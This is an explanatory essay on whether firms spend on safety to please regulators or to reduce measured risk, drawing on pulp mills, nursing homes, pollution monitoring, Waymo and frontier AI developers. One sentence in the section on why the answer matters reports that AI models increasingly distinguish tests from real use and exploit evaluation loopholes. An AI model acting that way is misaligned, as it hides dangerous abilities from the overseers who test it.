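# Whether regulatory relations or measured risk drive corporate safety spending

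## What does it mean to say that regulators, or risk, drive safety spending?

Companies that run paper mills, mines, railways, power stations or driverless taxis can injure people and pollute the places around them, and they spend money to prevent this. They also need permits, contracts and other things from public authorities, which can withhold them from a company they distrust. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) points out that researchers traditionally assumed a company pays for costly precautions only when the law demands them and a breach would probably bring a harsh penalty. Many companies do more than that. They may do so mainly to keep the authorities content, or mainly because they have measured a danger and want to reduce it, and the main reason may well differ between industries.

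One of the 14 pulp mills that Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied in North America, Australia and New Zealand spent $13 million on an odour control system that no law required. The mill had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints a year, and had received about 50 so far in the year of the interview. Like all such mills, it needed a permit for its discharges. It also operated in a highly competitive industry with uneven profits, where environmental managers have to fight for every large sum.

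Under what can be called the relations explanation, a firm like this spends to stay on good terms with the people who can withhold what it needs. Under the risk explanation, it estimates the harm it might do and spends where the money prevents the most harm. The odour system doesn't fit either explanation easily. Regulators had not asked for it, and they tend to give smell low priority because it does little demonstrable damage to health or wildlife. For the same reason, a mill that ranked its hazards by severity would probably have dealt with others first. The mill's officials said they wanted "to pacify the community", but an angry community can bring in the authorities. Another mill in the study, an Australian one, had gone to court three or four times, always over smell. The $13 million may therefore have indirectly protected the mill's relations with its regulator.

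### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending means the money, staff time, computing power or sales that a firm gives up to prevent harm, or to show that it is doing so. Harm includes pollution as well as accidents.

The cost of the mill's scrubbers and gas incinerator is easy to measure because they have a price. It is harder to put a cost on a delay, and spending on safety need not appear under "safety" in a company's accounts. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the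 company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Forgone sales also count as safety spending. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, lost permission to use California's freeways in November 2026. Potter (2026) noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order has no force.

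Some spending only demonstrates safety. Several pulp mills, for example, ran publicity campaigns in local schools, which did not reduce water pollution. The definition includes such spending because outsiders can seldom separate it from the rest, and because one activity often both demonstrates and improves safety. A test that a company runs for an inspector may also reveal a fault. Symbolic compliance means adopting policies and paperwork that satisfy outsiders while carrying on as before. Howard-Grenville, Nash and Coglianese (2006), in *Constructing the License to Operate*, cite studies in which firms with worse pollution records were sometimes more likely to join voluntary environmental programmes. They take this as a hint that such firms wanted a better image, though a dirty plant also has more to clean up.

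Doing more for safety or the environment than the law or a permit requires is called going beyond compliance. A firm can go well beyond compliance purely to avoid trouble with its regulator, so doing so doesn't prove that it cares about the risk itself. At nine pulp mills in the United States and Canada, for example, discharges of oxygen-depleting waste averaged 38% of the permitted limit, with a range from 18% to 85%. Gunningham and colleagues explain part of the gap as a "margin of safety" against violations, which makes a breakdown less likely to push a mill over its limit. They compare it to driving 5 mph below the limit on a well-policed road. Waymo's withdrawal from Phoenix could also reflect concern about either the risk or regulators, since its cars presumably have the same weakness there and officials in Arizona read the news from California.

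### What authorities hold

Regulatory relations are a firm's standing with the authorities that can grant, delay, tighten or refuse something it needs. What they hold varies a good deal by industry:

- Construction and discharge permits. New Zealand's planning law lets residents challenge any change to a mill's permit. One mill faced 169 submissions in 1994–95, and mills that ignored their neighbours risked waiting years for permission to install new equipment.
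- Operating licences. Waymo needs one California agency's permit to run cars without drivers and another's to charge for rides. It filed a request with the second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), on 28 January 2026, supplemented it in May and got approval on 14 August. Another driverless-car company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver, according to the California State Assembly.
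- Approved prices. Suppliers of electricity, water or rail track often have no competitor, and an authority decides what they may charge. It thereby decides how much of a safety programme the customers will pay for.
- Government contracts. In a dispute that began in February 2026, the US Department of Defense has sought to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had tried to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems, and its rival OpenAI signed a contract of its own a day after the government acted, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.
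- Access to a market. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them.

Enforcement covers the inspections, fines, orders and publicity an authority uses to make firms obey. Regulatory relations are broader and do not depend only on whether a firm has complied. A regulator can take a long time to approve a request from a company that has broken no rules, and it may give the benefit of the doubt to one with a few past violations.

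Consent from people other than the authorities also matters. Managers and scholars use the phrase "licence to operate" for the legal, social and economic acceptance that a firm needs to stay in business. The social licence is the part that neighbours, campaigners and the public give without any law being involved.

### Whose risk, and who measures it

Measured risk is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The firm or someone else may make the estimate.

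Waymo has an unusually good measure of its crash risk. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes in 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 than human drivers would have had. Waymo built the human baseline from police reports and adjusted it for the minor crashes that drivers never report. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a check by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. In a smaller sample of about 50 million miles, they found an injury-crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. Their results for crashes of all kinds varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

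California restricted the company anyway. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, while Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. The company's figure and the department's order can both be sound, because Waymo's 82% comes only from city streets and doesn't measure how the cars behave around a road crew on a freeway.

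Some of the loss from an accident falls on the firm, through wrecked equipment, lost business and legal claims, and the rest falls on other people. A firm that sets its safety spending strictly by measured risk, but counts only its own losses, will therefore spend too little from the public's point of view.

Let *s* be what the firm spends on prevention in a year, *p(s)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *L* the firm's own loss if the accident happens, and *H* the harm to everyone else. The firm does best for itself by minimizing *s + p(s)L*, while the public would want to minimize *s + p(s)(L + H)*. If each extra dollar reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before, the firm stops when one more dollar would reduce its own expected loss by a dollar. That extra dollar would also reduce the expected harm to others by *H/L* dollars.

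In an invented example, an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the firm $200 million and its neighbours $800 million. New equipment costing $3 million a year would halve that chance, saving the firm an expected $1 million a year and its neighbours $4 million. The equipment is worth buying for society as a whole, but the firm will not buy it if it counts only its own savings.

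Laws on artificial intelligence illustrate how far the harm a company causes can exceed what it stands to lose. American state bills on the most powerful AI models define a catastrophe as roughly 50 to 100 deaths or more, or over $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act, one of the resulting laws, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are for breaching the act, and a disaster would cost a developer far more in lawsuits and lost customers. But the harm could still exceed everything the company owns, which is the most it can lose.

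Regulators can narrow the gap by adding to *L*. If they would close a mill over a spill, the mill also stands to lose from the spill. Managers often describe trouble with the authorities as one more risk, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A corporate official told Gunningham and colleagues that good environmental behaviour was "risk management", since the company could not afford to have its operations closed down. To keep the question answerable, measured risk has to mean the risk of harm to people, property or the environment, and the danger of losing a permit has to count as part of regulatory relations.

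### Other motives

Several other motives could produce the same spending. A firm may fear lawsuits or want a lower insurance premium. Customers may demand a safer product, as some buyers of Canadian pulp did after Greenpeace organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper. Investors may reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence of why they rose. Staff may not want to work for a company with a bad reputation, and managers may think the spending is the right thing to do.

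There is some evidence for that last motive. Howard-Grenville and colleagues describe two competing factories a few miles apart that make the same component for the same customers, employ the same number of people and have similar environmental records. One joined a federal voluntary programme and the other did not. Across five such pairs, interviews pointed to differences inside the companies, including how managers earned their rewards and what sort of company they thought they worked for. External pressure, from regulators or anyone else, does not fully explain why companies' choices vary.

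### The case of AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models. California's law adds a size test of more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

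A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes publicly to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it.

Unlike pulp mills, these companies do not need a license from most governments before they release an AI model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, but that section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November,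 according to Tam's *United States*. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will from January 2027, but developers that comply do not need approval to launch a model.

Observers disagree about how much the missing licence matters. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. Its best evidence comes from the summer of 2026. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not release the model broadly until the government approved in July. A company would find it hard to refuse a request made so soon after a rival was punished. On the other hand, a mill can read its permit, whereas *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported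 in October that the government had still not published its framework. AI developers therefore do have regulatory relations to protect, but they may have to guess what the government requires.

### Why the answer matters

If a firm spends to satisfy an authority, its spending can fall when the authority changes, even though the danger stays the same. A new government may have other priorities, or a strict inspector may retire. The firm will also tend to spend on whatever the authority can see. A government that wants more safety from such a firm has to keep asking for the right measures.

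Spending that follows measured risk should survive a change of government, but it neglects any danger the measurements miss. Waymo's street mileage could not have revealed the danger of freeway construction zones. The problem may be worse for AI models, because a model can affect the result of its own test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

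## How could anyone tell the two motives apart?

Suppose a safety project costs a firm *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident by *d*. The accident would cost the firm *L*. The authority also gives the firm something in return for the project, perhaps a quicker permit, which is worth *V*. Each year the project is then worth

*dL + V − c*

to the firm. If the risk explanation is right, *dL* decides most projects. If the relations explanation is right, *V* does.

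An imaginary chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 million. It can afford one of two projects, each costing $0.8 million a year. Project A replaces corroded pipes where inspectors never look. It cuts the chance of an accident to 1%, which saves the plant an expected $1.0 million a year. Project B puts a new alarm panel by the front gate. It cuts the chance to only 1.9%, which saves an expected $0.1 million a year, but the inspectors like it and may speed up a permit.

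| What the authority does | Net value of A (pipes) | Net value of B (panel) | The plant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing for either | $0.2m | −$0.7m | A |
| Gives a fast permit worth $6m for the panel | $0.2m | $5.3m | B |
| Gives a fast permit worth $6m for the pipes | $6.2m | −$0.7m | A |

The panel pays better if the fast permit is worth more than $0.9 million, which isn't much to a large plant waiting to open a new production line. The managers may worry about the pipes and still find the panel more profitable.

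In the last row, the authority sees the risk accurately and rewards the pipes instead. A plant that wants the permit now picks A, and so does a plant that considers only accidents, so we can no longer infer the motive from the choice. A firm whose spending closely follows its hazards may care about the hazards, or it may only be trying to satisfy a regulator who judges them accurately.

Real regulators seem to fall somewhere in between. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) studied American nursing homes, which inspectors visit and rate about once a year. Healthier patients may choose better homes, so the paper compared people who happened to live nearer to a high-rated home with people who lived nearer to a low-rated one. A stay in a high-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. But the ratings explained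 only about a tenth of the variation in how homes affected their patients' survival, so the inspectors missed most of it. At the imaginary plant, the new pipes would be the better choice only if an authority that rewards whatever it notices noticed them more than 85% of the time.

Fines fit into the same model. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, considers a plant that faces a surprise inspection with probability *π* and a fine *F* for each hazard it has left alone. An inspected plant has to fix the hazard anyway, so leaving it alone only saves money if no inspector comes. The plant will therefore accept a loss of up to *Fπ/(1 − π)* on the fix. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, and its average fine is about $5,000. With a 1% chance of inspection, the plant would accept a loss of about $50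 to avoid that fine. The odds are higher in the dangerous industries OSHA targets, but if relations with authorities drive a lot of safety spending, the reason is probably permits, contracts and the threat of closure, since ordinary fines are too small.

### Five signs

When the authority changes but the danger stays the same, only *V* changes in the model, so any change in spending points to regulatory relations. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to corporate charity in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*. When a member of Congress joins a committee that handles issues a company lobbies on, the company's foundation gives more to charities in that member's district. When the member leaves Congress, the giving drops for a while. The district's need for charity presumably hasn't changed in either case.

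They also estimated how much of the giving was political, using campaign donations as a benchmark and assuming those were entirely political. Charitable giving responded to committee seats about one-sixteenth as strongly as campaign donations did, which implies that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. This estimate depends on the assumptions, and would double to 12.6% if a committee seat raised the payoff from campaign money twice as much as the payoff from charity. Safety budgets may divide similarly, with part of the spending responding to the authorities and the rest to risk, lawsuits, customers or conviction.

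In the reverse case, the firm learns something new about a risk while the authority stays the same. Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant discovers that the accident would cost $300 million. Replacing the pipes is now worth $2.2 million a year after costs. If the fast permit is worth $2 million, the panel is worth only $1.5 million, and the plant switches from the panel to the pipes. If the permit is worth $6 million, the panel is still worth much more than the pipes, and the plant keeps it. A firm that changes its spending in response to such information is therefore giving measured risk real weight.

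Cases that separate the two motives are hard to find because news of a danger usually reaches the regulator as well. A near miss that the firm didn't have to report would be ideal, but outsiders seldom hear of one. Researchers can look up when an inspector visited or a government fell, but usually not what a firm's engineers knew. Published evidence may therefore make regulatory relations look more important than they are, because their influence is easier to detect.

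A firm that spends on safety to keep good relations with its regulator will also do more about hazards the regulator can see than about equally serious ones it can't. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air on only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares monitored days with other days at these sites, using data from a NASA satellite that passes over daily. Between 2001 and 2013, the satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost nothing when its air had been clean. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and the gap disappeared where a monitor was shut down.

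Those checks make the weather and the working week unlikely explanations, since neither runs on a six-day cycle. Factories were probably not acting alone, though. The EPA judges whole counties by the readings, and cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. The 1.6% difference is also small, so most of whatever kept the air clean on monitored days kept working on the other five.

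Spending that clusters around inspections and licence renewals can also show that a firm is trying to satisfy its regulator. In American nursing homes, inspections are unannounced, but about three-quarters of them come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) tracked the homes' effort week by week, using payroll records and data on care such as how many patients received antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then fell, and rose again as the next inspection approached. It rose sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as we would expect if the homes were anticipating inspections.

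Chen and Dillender looked at the days around the inspection. At the peak, nurses at the average home worked about 10 more hours a day in total, and nurse assistants about 7 more. Nearly all the changes had disappeared by the day after the inspectors left.

Frail patients need care all year, so a home responding only to risk would have no reason to behave like this. Clustering is weaker evidence in other industries. A refinery may do most of its maintenance during a planned shutdown because that is cheapest, and the shutdown may happen to fall near a licence renewal. But Gandhi and colleagues show that the time since the last inspection also helps predict the next one in mines, restaurants and drug factories, so researchers could look for the same cycle there.

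A final test is whether the spending reduces harm or only produces paperwork. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit, and until a recent experiment every plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking proper readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles, but the paper put the true figure at 59%. The plants were paying for good standing with the regulator, and hardly any of the money went toward cleaner air.

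The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Managers may have made the cuts because they saw honest readings for the first time and were alarmed. Duflo and colleagues think it more likely that the plants expected the regulator to learn the truth. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties from Gujarat's regulator, and this fits that explanation.

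So relations with a regulator can produce real safety as well as false paperwork. The nursing home results also suggest this, because patients were more likely to survive in the weeks when effort was high. A fall in harm shows that the spending was more than symbolic compliance, but it does not show what motivated it.

### Traps, and some ways around them

Inspectors go to dangerous sites, so a simple comparison may show more accidents at inspected workplaces than at others and make inspections look useless or harmful. If the inspected firms also spend more on safety, either the inspector or the danger could be the reason. *The Effects of Occupational Safety and Health Interventions*, a study of New Zealand workplaces in the 1990s, found a modest deterrent effect on the firms that inspectors dealt with, but the effect did not hold up once the analysis allowed for influence running in both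 directions.

Random inspections deal with this problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, the inspected sites should have been no more dangerous than the others to begin with.

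Even random inspections can't separate the effect of pressure from that of information, because an inspector who threatens a fine may also point out a hazard that the manager had missed or underrated. Watson compared plants that OSHA had fined with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Plants fined less than $100 per worker were later less likely to close than the unfined plants, and they employed about 5% more people. Watson interprets this to mean that inspectors had made them fix hazards that were worth fixing anyway.

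One way to tell fear from learning is to see whether the change lasts after the inspector leaves. A manager who has learned something should still know it a month later, whereas fear of the inspector should fade. The extra staff at the nursing homes were gone overnight, so learning doesn't seem to explain why they were there.

The two motives are also hard to tell apart because rules follow accidents. After an accident, a firm learns about a danger and faces the regulator in the same week. On Route 101, for instance, Waymo learned of a weakness and lost its freeway permission almost at once, so any repair it makes now fits both explanations. Accident rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody does anything, and both the firm and the regulator can then claim the credit.

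A sudden change of law or government is more useful if an accident didn't cause it. An election fought over taxes, for example, can replace the head of a safety agency while firms' equipment stays the same. Researchers can then compare the firms that agency regulates with similar firms under a different regulator. Firms can see an election coming and may adjust early, which would make their response look smaller than it was. AI developers are harder to study this way because their models have grown more capable while governments changed course.

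Relying on what firms report about their own hazards is also risky. In Gujarat, the auditors' figures would have led a researcher to think that nearly all the plants were controlling their particles well. Public bodies do similar things. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether more than 1,300 American air monitors tended to be off on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on such days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. A firm can also decide what to buy and then write a risk assessment to justify it, so that its spending matches its "measured risk" perfectly. The better studies use numbers that the firm doesn't control, such as satellite images, death records or a second team's readings.

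Managers' explanations are useful but not reliable. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) points out that a company may do the same good deed for profit, out of altruism or because activists threaten it. In public, the manager has an obvious reason to mention the altruism. Inside the company, the same manager may tell the finance department that a permit is in danger, because that argument gets the money. The manager may be sincere both times and still not know which consideration led to the decision.

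Researchers can compare matched sites instead of asking companies why they spend. A gap in spending between two plants with the same hazards but different regulators suggests that regulatory relations matter, while a gap between plants with the same regulator but different hazards suggests that risk does. If the plants share both, as the neighbouring factories paired by Howard-Grenville and colleagues roughly did, something else must explain any difference in spending.

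Researchers can only match plants on what they have measured. Watson paired fined and unfined plants by state, industry, year of inspection, size, pay and several other characteristics, but not by how dangerous they were beforehand. OSHA sets its fines mainly by how serious the danger is, so the fined plants were probably more dangerous. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, though, which supports Watson's comparison.

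## What does the theory of the licence to operate say?

One theory of why firms go beyond compliance grew out of a phrase executives already used. *The social license to operate* (2019), a conference paper on mining, traces the "social licence to operate" to a World Bank meeting in March 1997, where Jim Cooney of the Canadian mining company Placer Dome used the phrase. Cooney was thinking of mines in developing countries, where local opponents could disrupt a project that had all its government permits. According to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, he has described approval as having two tracks, one for the permit and one for the support of local communities and their allies.

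The expression is older than that. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, searched old newspapers and wrote to some of its early users. By 1993 the British chemical company ICI had a community team on Teesside whose stated aims included protecting its "licence to operate". A British inquiry into the future of business used the phrase 14 times in its final report of 1995. Mark Goyder, who ran the inquiry, recalled hearing it in 1992 from a former BP managing director, who said it was common in the extractive industries. Vanclay did not find out who coined it.

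These early users connected public opinion with regulation. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a dissatisfied community might regulate business through its government, and that a company able to show good results could avoid this. In 1996 the chairman of the Dutch chemical company DSM complained that his industry's poor image made land and permits harder to get and governments more willing to tax the industry.

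### Three licences

Academics picked up the phrase "licence to operate" from pulp mill staff during fieldwork in 1999. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) turned it into a theory in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* by dividing the licence into three. The legal licence is the set of laws and permits that bind the firm. The social licence is what neighbours, campaigners and the wider public will accept. The economic licence is what investors, lenders and customers demand, including a reasonable return. Only the legal licence has terms that a manager can look up, and even those leave room for negotiation.

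The theory is mostly about how these licences affect one another. Neighbours who hate a mill's smell can't cancel its permit, but they can complain to the agency that issued it, sue the mill or alarm its customers. Officials then tighten the permit or enforce it harder, and a firm that expects this may spend before officials act.

The whole sequence took place in British Columbia. In November 1988 dioxins, toxic and very persistent compounds produced by bleaching with chlorine, turned up in shellfish near one of the mills in the study. Campaigners staged dramatic demonstrations against the mill and its parent company. The next year the province tightened its limits on conventional pollutants and raised its fines, and in 1991 it ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. The mills made most of the cuts well before the deadline, going from between 0.6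 and 6 kg of these compounds per ton of pulp in 1991 to between 0.2 and 0.7 kg by 1998. The parent company of the mill near the shellfish had announced in 1988, before any of the new rules, that it would rebuild the mill, and by 1989 it was spending C$1 billion on modernisation and expansion. German customers were soon asking for chlorine-free pulp as well, so all three licences gave mills reason to cut their discharges, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

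A mill in Georgia is a clearer example of a firm acting ahead of its permit. In the early 1990s Greenpeace activists climbed its parent company's headquarters and hung a banner there. In February 1993 the company appointed a well-known former regulator as its senior vice-president for the environment. The mill's discharges of oxygen-depleting waste fell from about 15,000 pounds a day in late 1990 to about 5,000 by late 1996, and its discharges of suspended solids fell rapidly before a new permit arrived in November 1995. Gunningham and colleagues think bad publicity alone started the improvement and the expected permit later helped keep it going.

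A firm that doesn't care what its neighbours think may still have a reason to keep them calm, because their objections can delay its permits. In an invented example, a delay to a mill's next permit would cost it $20 million, and angry neighbours would raise the chance of a delay from 5% to 25%. Keeping them calm is then worth $4 million to the mill. If the neighbours lost their right to object, the mill would lose this reason to listen to them. New Zealand's planning law gave neighbours a right to object, and mills there reported that they had become much more responsive to local concerns. Some of what managers call social pressure may therefore be concern about regulatory relations.

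Good standing with neighbours can also help a firm with officials. One American mill wanted to clean up a contaminated site, but the government was reluctant to approve its plan. Environmental groups took the mill's side, and the agencies agreed to a settlement without going to court. The mill's environmental manager said that this saved millions of dollars. Another company disliked the dioxin limit in its new permit but didn't appeal, because that would have sent the wrong message to the community, although it said that every other pulp company in the state had appealed.

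The economic licence mostly limits how far a firm can go in cutting pollution. The rebuilt mill in British Columbia began making pulp without chlorine, but the paper was cream-coloured and cost more to make. Too few customers wanted it, and after mounting losses the mill went back to using some chlorine. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, partly to protect itself against future regulation. The mill's chlorinated discharges fell far below the limit the EPA eventually set. But the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors when pulp prices dropped, and Champion sold it in 1999. Spending ahead of the rules can be a costly mistake if they turn out weaker than expected.

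### What the pulp mills did

Gunningham and colleagues chose 14 mills that all made bleached pulp with the same technology, so that the mills would face similar hazards in different surroundings. Four were in Washington state, three in Georgia, four in British Columbia and three in Australia and New Zealand. A fifteenth mill closed before the researchers had enough data on it. They chose eight mills for their location alone, three for an excellent environmental reputation, two for an average or poor one, and one because its owner also ran two others in the study. They conducted about 70 interviews, including with mill managers, regulators for ten of the mills and activists for six.

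The nine American and Canadian mills that kept their oxygen-depleting waste far below the permitted limit did the same with suspended solids. Their discharges averaged about 37% of the limit across the two pollutants. A margin of safety explains part of the gap, but the explanation for the rest has to come from the interviews, in which managers kept bringing up their neighbours. Managers at one mill said they feared the public and the media more than legal penalties.

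The researchers admit that they could not meaningfully quantify social pressure. Activists demanded different things of different mills, and the mills reshaped those demands as they responded. The case for the social licence therefore rests on what people said and on comparisons between particular mills.

The most useful comparison is between two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies. One was on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The other was the main employer in a small town miles from any large city. In 1998–99 the city mill discharged about 1,270 kg of oxygen-depleting waste a day. The small-town mill had a larger parent company, but the researchers estimate that it would have discharged about 4,730 kg a day even without the second, dirtier process it also ran. Since both mills had the same regulator,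 something else probably explains much of the gap, and pressure from neighbours is a good candidate. But the city mill became open to local activists only after a change of management, so the mills differed in their managers as well as their neighbours.

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, examined the same mills' discharge records to see what the cleaner ones had in common. They found that regulation was the main cause of the industry's long improvement. The largest cuts came from expensive equipment, especially wastewater treatment plants and the switch from chlorine to chlorine dioxide for bleaching, and firms had made these investments largely in response to pending or expected rules. Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 pulp mills reduced their oxygen-depleting waste per ton of pulp by 91%.

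Regulation was much worse at explaining why some mills were cleaner than others. American officials had a reputation for stricter, more legalistic enforcement, but American mills were no cleaner on average than the rest. Mills in the same state or province differed as much as mills in different ones. A mill's permit limits were only weakly related to what it actually discharged. Regulators seem to have made the whole industry cleaner without determining which mills would be cleanest.

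Earlier profits explained some of the remaining differences. A parent company's earnings in 1998–99 had no clear connection with its mill's pollution in those years, but companies that earned more in 1990–94 generally had cleaner mills at the end of the decade. This makes sense if equipment takes years to pay for and install.

Management style was the best predictor of how much a mill polluted. The researchers used the interviews to sort the mills into types before they analysed the pollution data. "Reluctant compliers" did what the law required without enthusiasm, while "true believers" looked for improvements and worked closely with regulators and activists. The true believers discharged an average of about 1,290 kg of oxygen-depleting waste a day. The types in between averaged more, and the only clear reluctant complier, the small-town mill, discharged more than the average for any other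 type. Across all the mills with data, the correlation between style and this kind of pollution was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That is a strong relationship for so few mills, but it is easy to overinterpret. The researchers judged management style partly by what managers had done, including how well they trained staff and audited their own work, so a well-run mill would score well almost by definition. Companies with higher profits in the early 1990s also tended to have more ambitious managers later. With only 14 mills, Kagan and colleagues could not statistically separate the effect of style from that of profits.

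### Similar pressures, different choices

If managers interpret outside pressure in their own way, plants under the same pressure should sometimes make different choices. Howard-Grenville and colleagues tested this with their five pairs of similar factories. Only one factory in each pair had joined the National Environmental Performance Track, a voluntary EPA programme. Members promised to do more than the law required and to report on their progress. In return they got public recognition, less paperwork and a low priority for routine federal inspections.

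All ten factories had clean compliance records for at least the previous two years, and toxic releases had fallen over the long run at nine of them. The managers described similar demands from regulators, customers and neighbours. Three things inside the companies differed:

- Incentives. Managers at the factories that joined had bosses who supported such projects and let them take the initiative. Several at the others had to leave the decision to head office or saw little reward in joining.
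- Identity. Managers at the factories that joined described environmental excellence as part of what their company stood for. The others talked more practically about operating safely and "doing the right thing".
- Interest in recognition. The factories that joined valued awards and a good name with regulators. The others cared less about being seen to do well, and some of their managers openly distrusted the EPA.

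One manager whose factory had stayed out said, "EPA wants a partnership. I'm looking for a cop." Another said that a plant run to satisfy the agency's checklist "would probably blow up". These managers claimed to put real hazards ahead of good relations with the regulator, while managers whose factories had joined worked hard at those relations. But the two groups had similar records on compliance and toxic releases, so a factory's interest in pleasing the regulator was a poor indicator of how well it protected the environment.

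Ten factories is a small sample, and at nine of them the researchers interviewed only one person. That person already knew whether the factory had joined and may have been justifying the decision. Joining also took little work for a factory that already had good systems, and one manager estimated a few hours. A company's identity might matter less in a decision that costs $13 million.

### Firms that few people watch

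Pulp mills smell, produce plumes of steam and stay in one place, so people notice them. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines American trucking, which has none of these features. The industry has many small firms in fierce competition, and its trucks move from town to town. The best equipment for controlling diesel fumes was expensive, and the law required little. Small firms faced minimal social pressure, and their environmental performance depended on what made economic sense in their part of the market. The researchers concluded that such firms were unlikely to improve much without strong direct regulation.

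Lynch-Wood and Williamson (2015), in *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, interviewed owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturing firms. Social pressure was generally weak, and regulation remained essential. Some firms did respond to outsiders, but usually to someone with a narrow complaint of their own, and they tended to choose a cheap and easy fix. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, found that smaller firms in the electroplating and chemical industries worried far more about enforcement than large ones did. The general effect of years of inspections and penalties mattered most, more than any particular penalty.

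The balance between the three licences therefore depends on the firm. A large, well-known company has to satisfy several audiences, while the owner of six trucks may have only customers and the law to think about. Most of the examples that made the theory popular come from large, well-known companies.

Other critics object to the social licence even where it is strong. Owen and Kemp, who study mining, argue that it serves to manage opposition. The early history gives them some support. Cooney's *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* traces the idea to mining companies' efforts to deal with political and social risks to their projects. Joyce and Thomson's *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (2000) introduced it to the mining industry as a response to a growing corporate risk. Some pulp mills tried to buy off objections to their emissions by offering the community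 better drinking water, which may have been a fair bargain but left the emissions unchanged.
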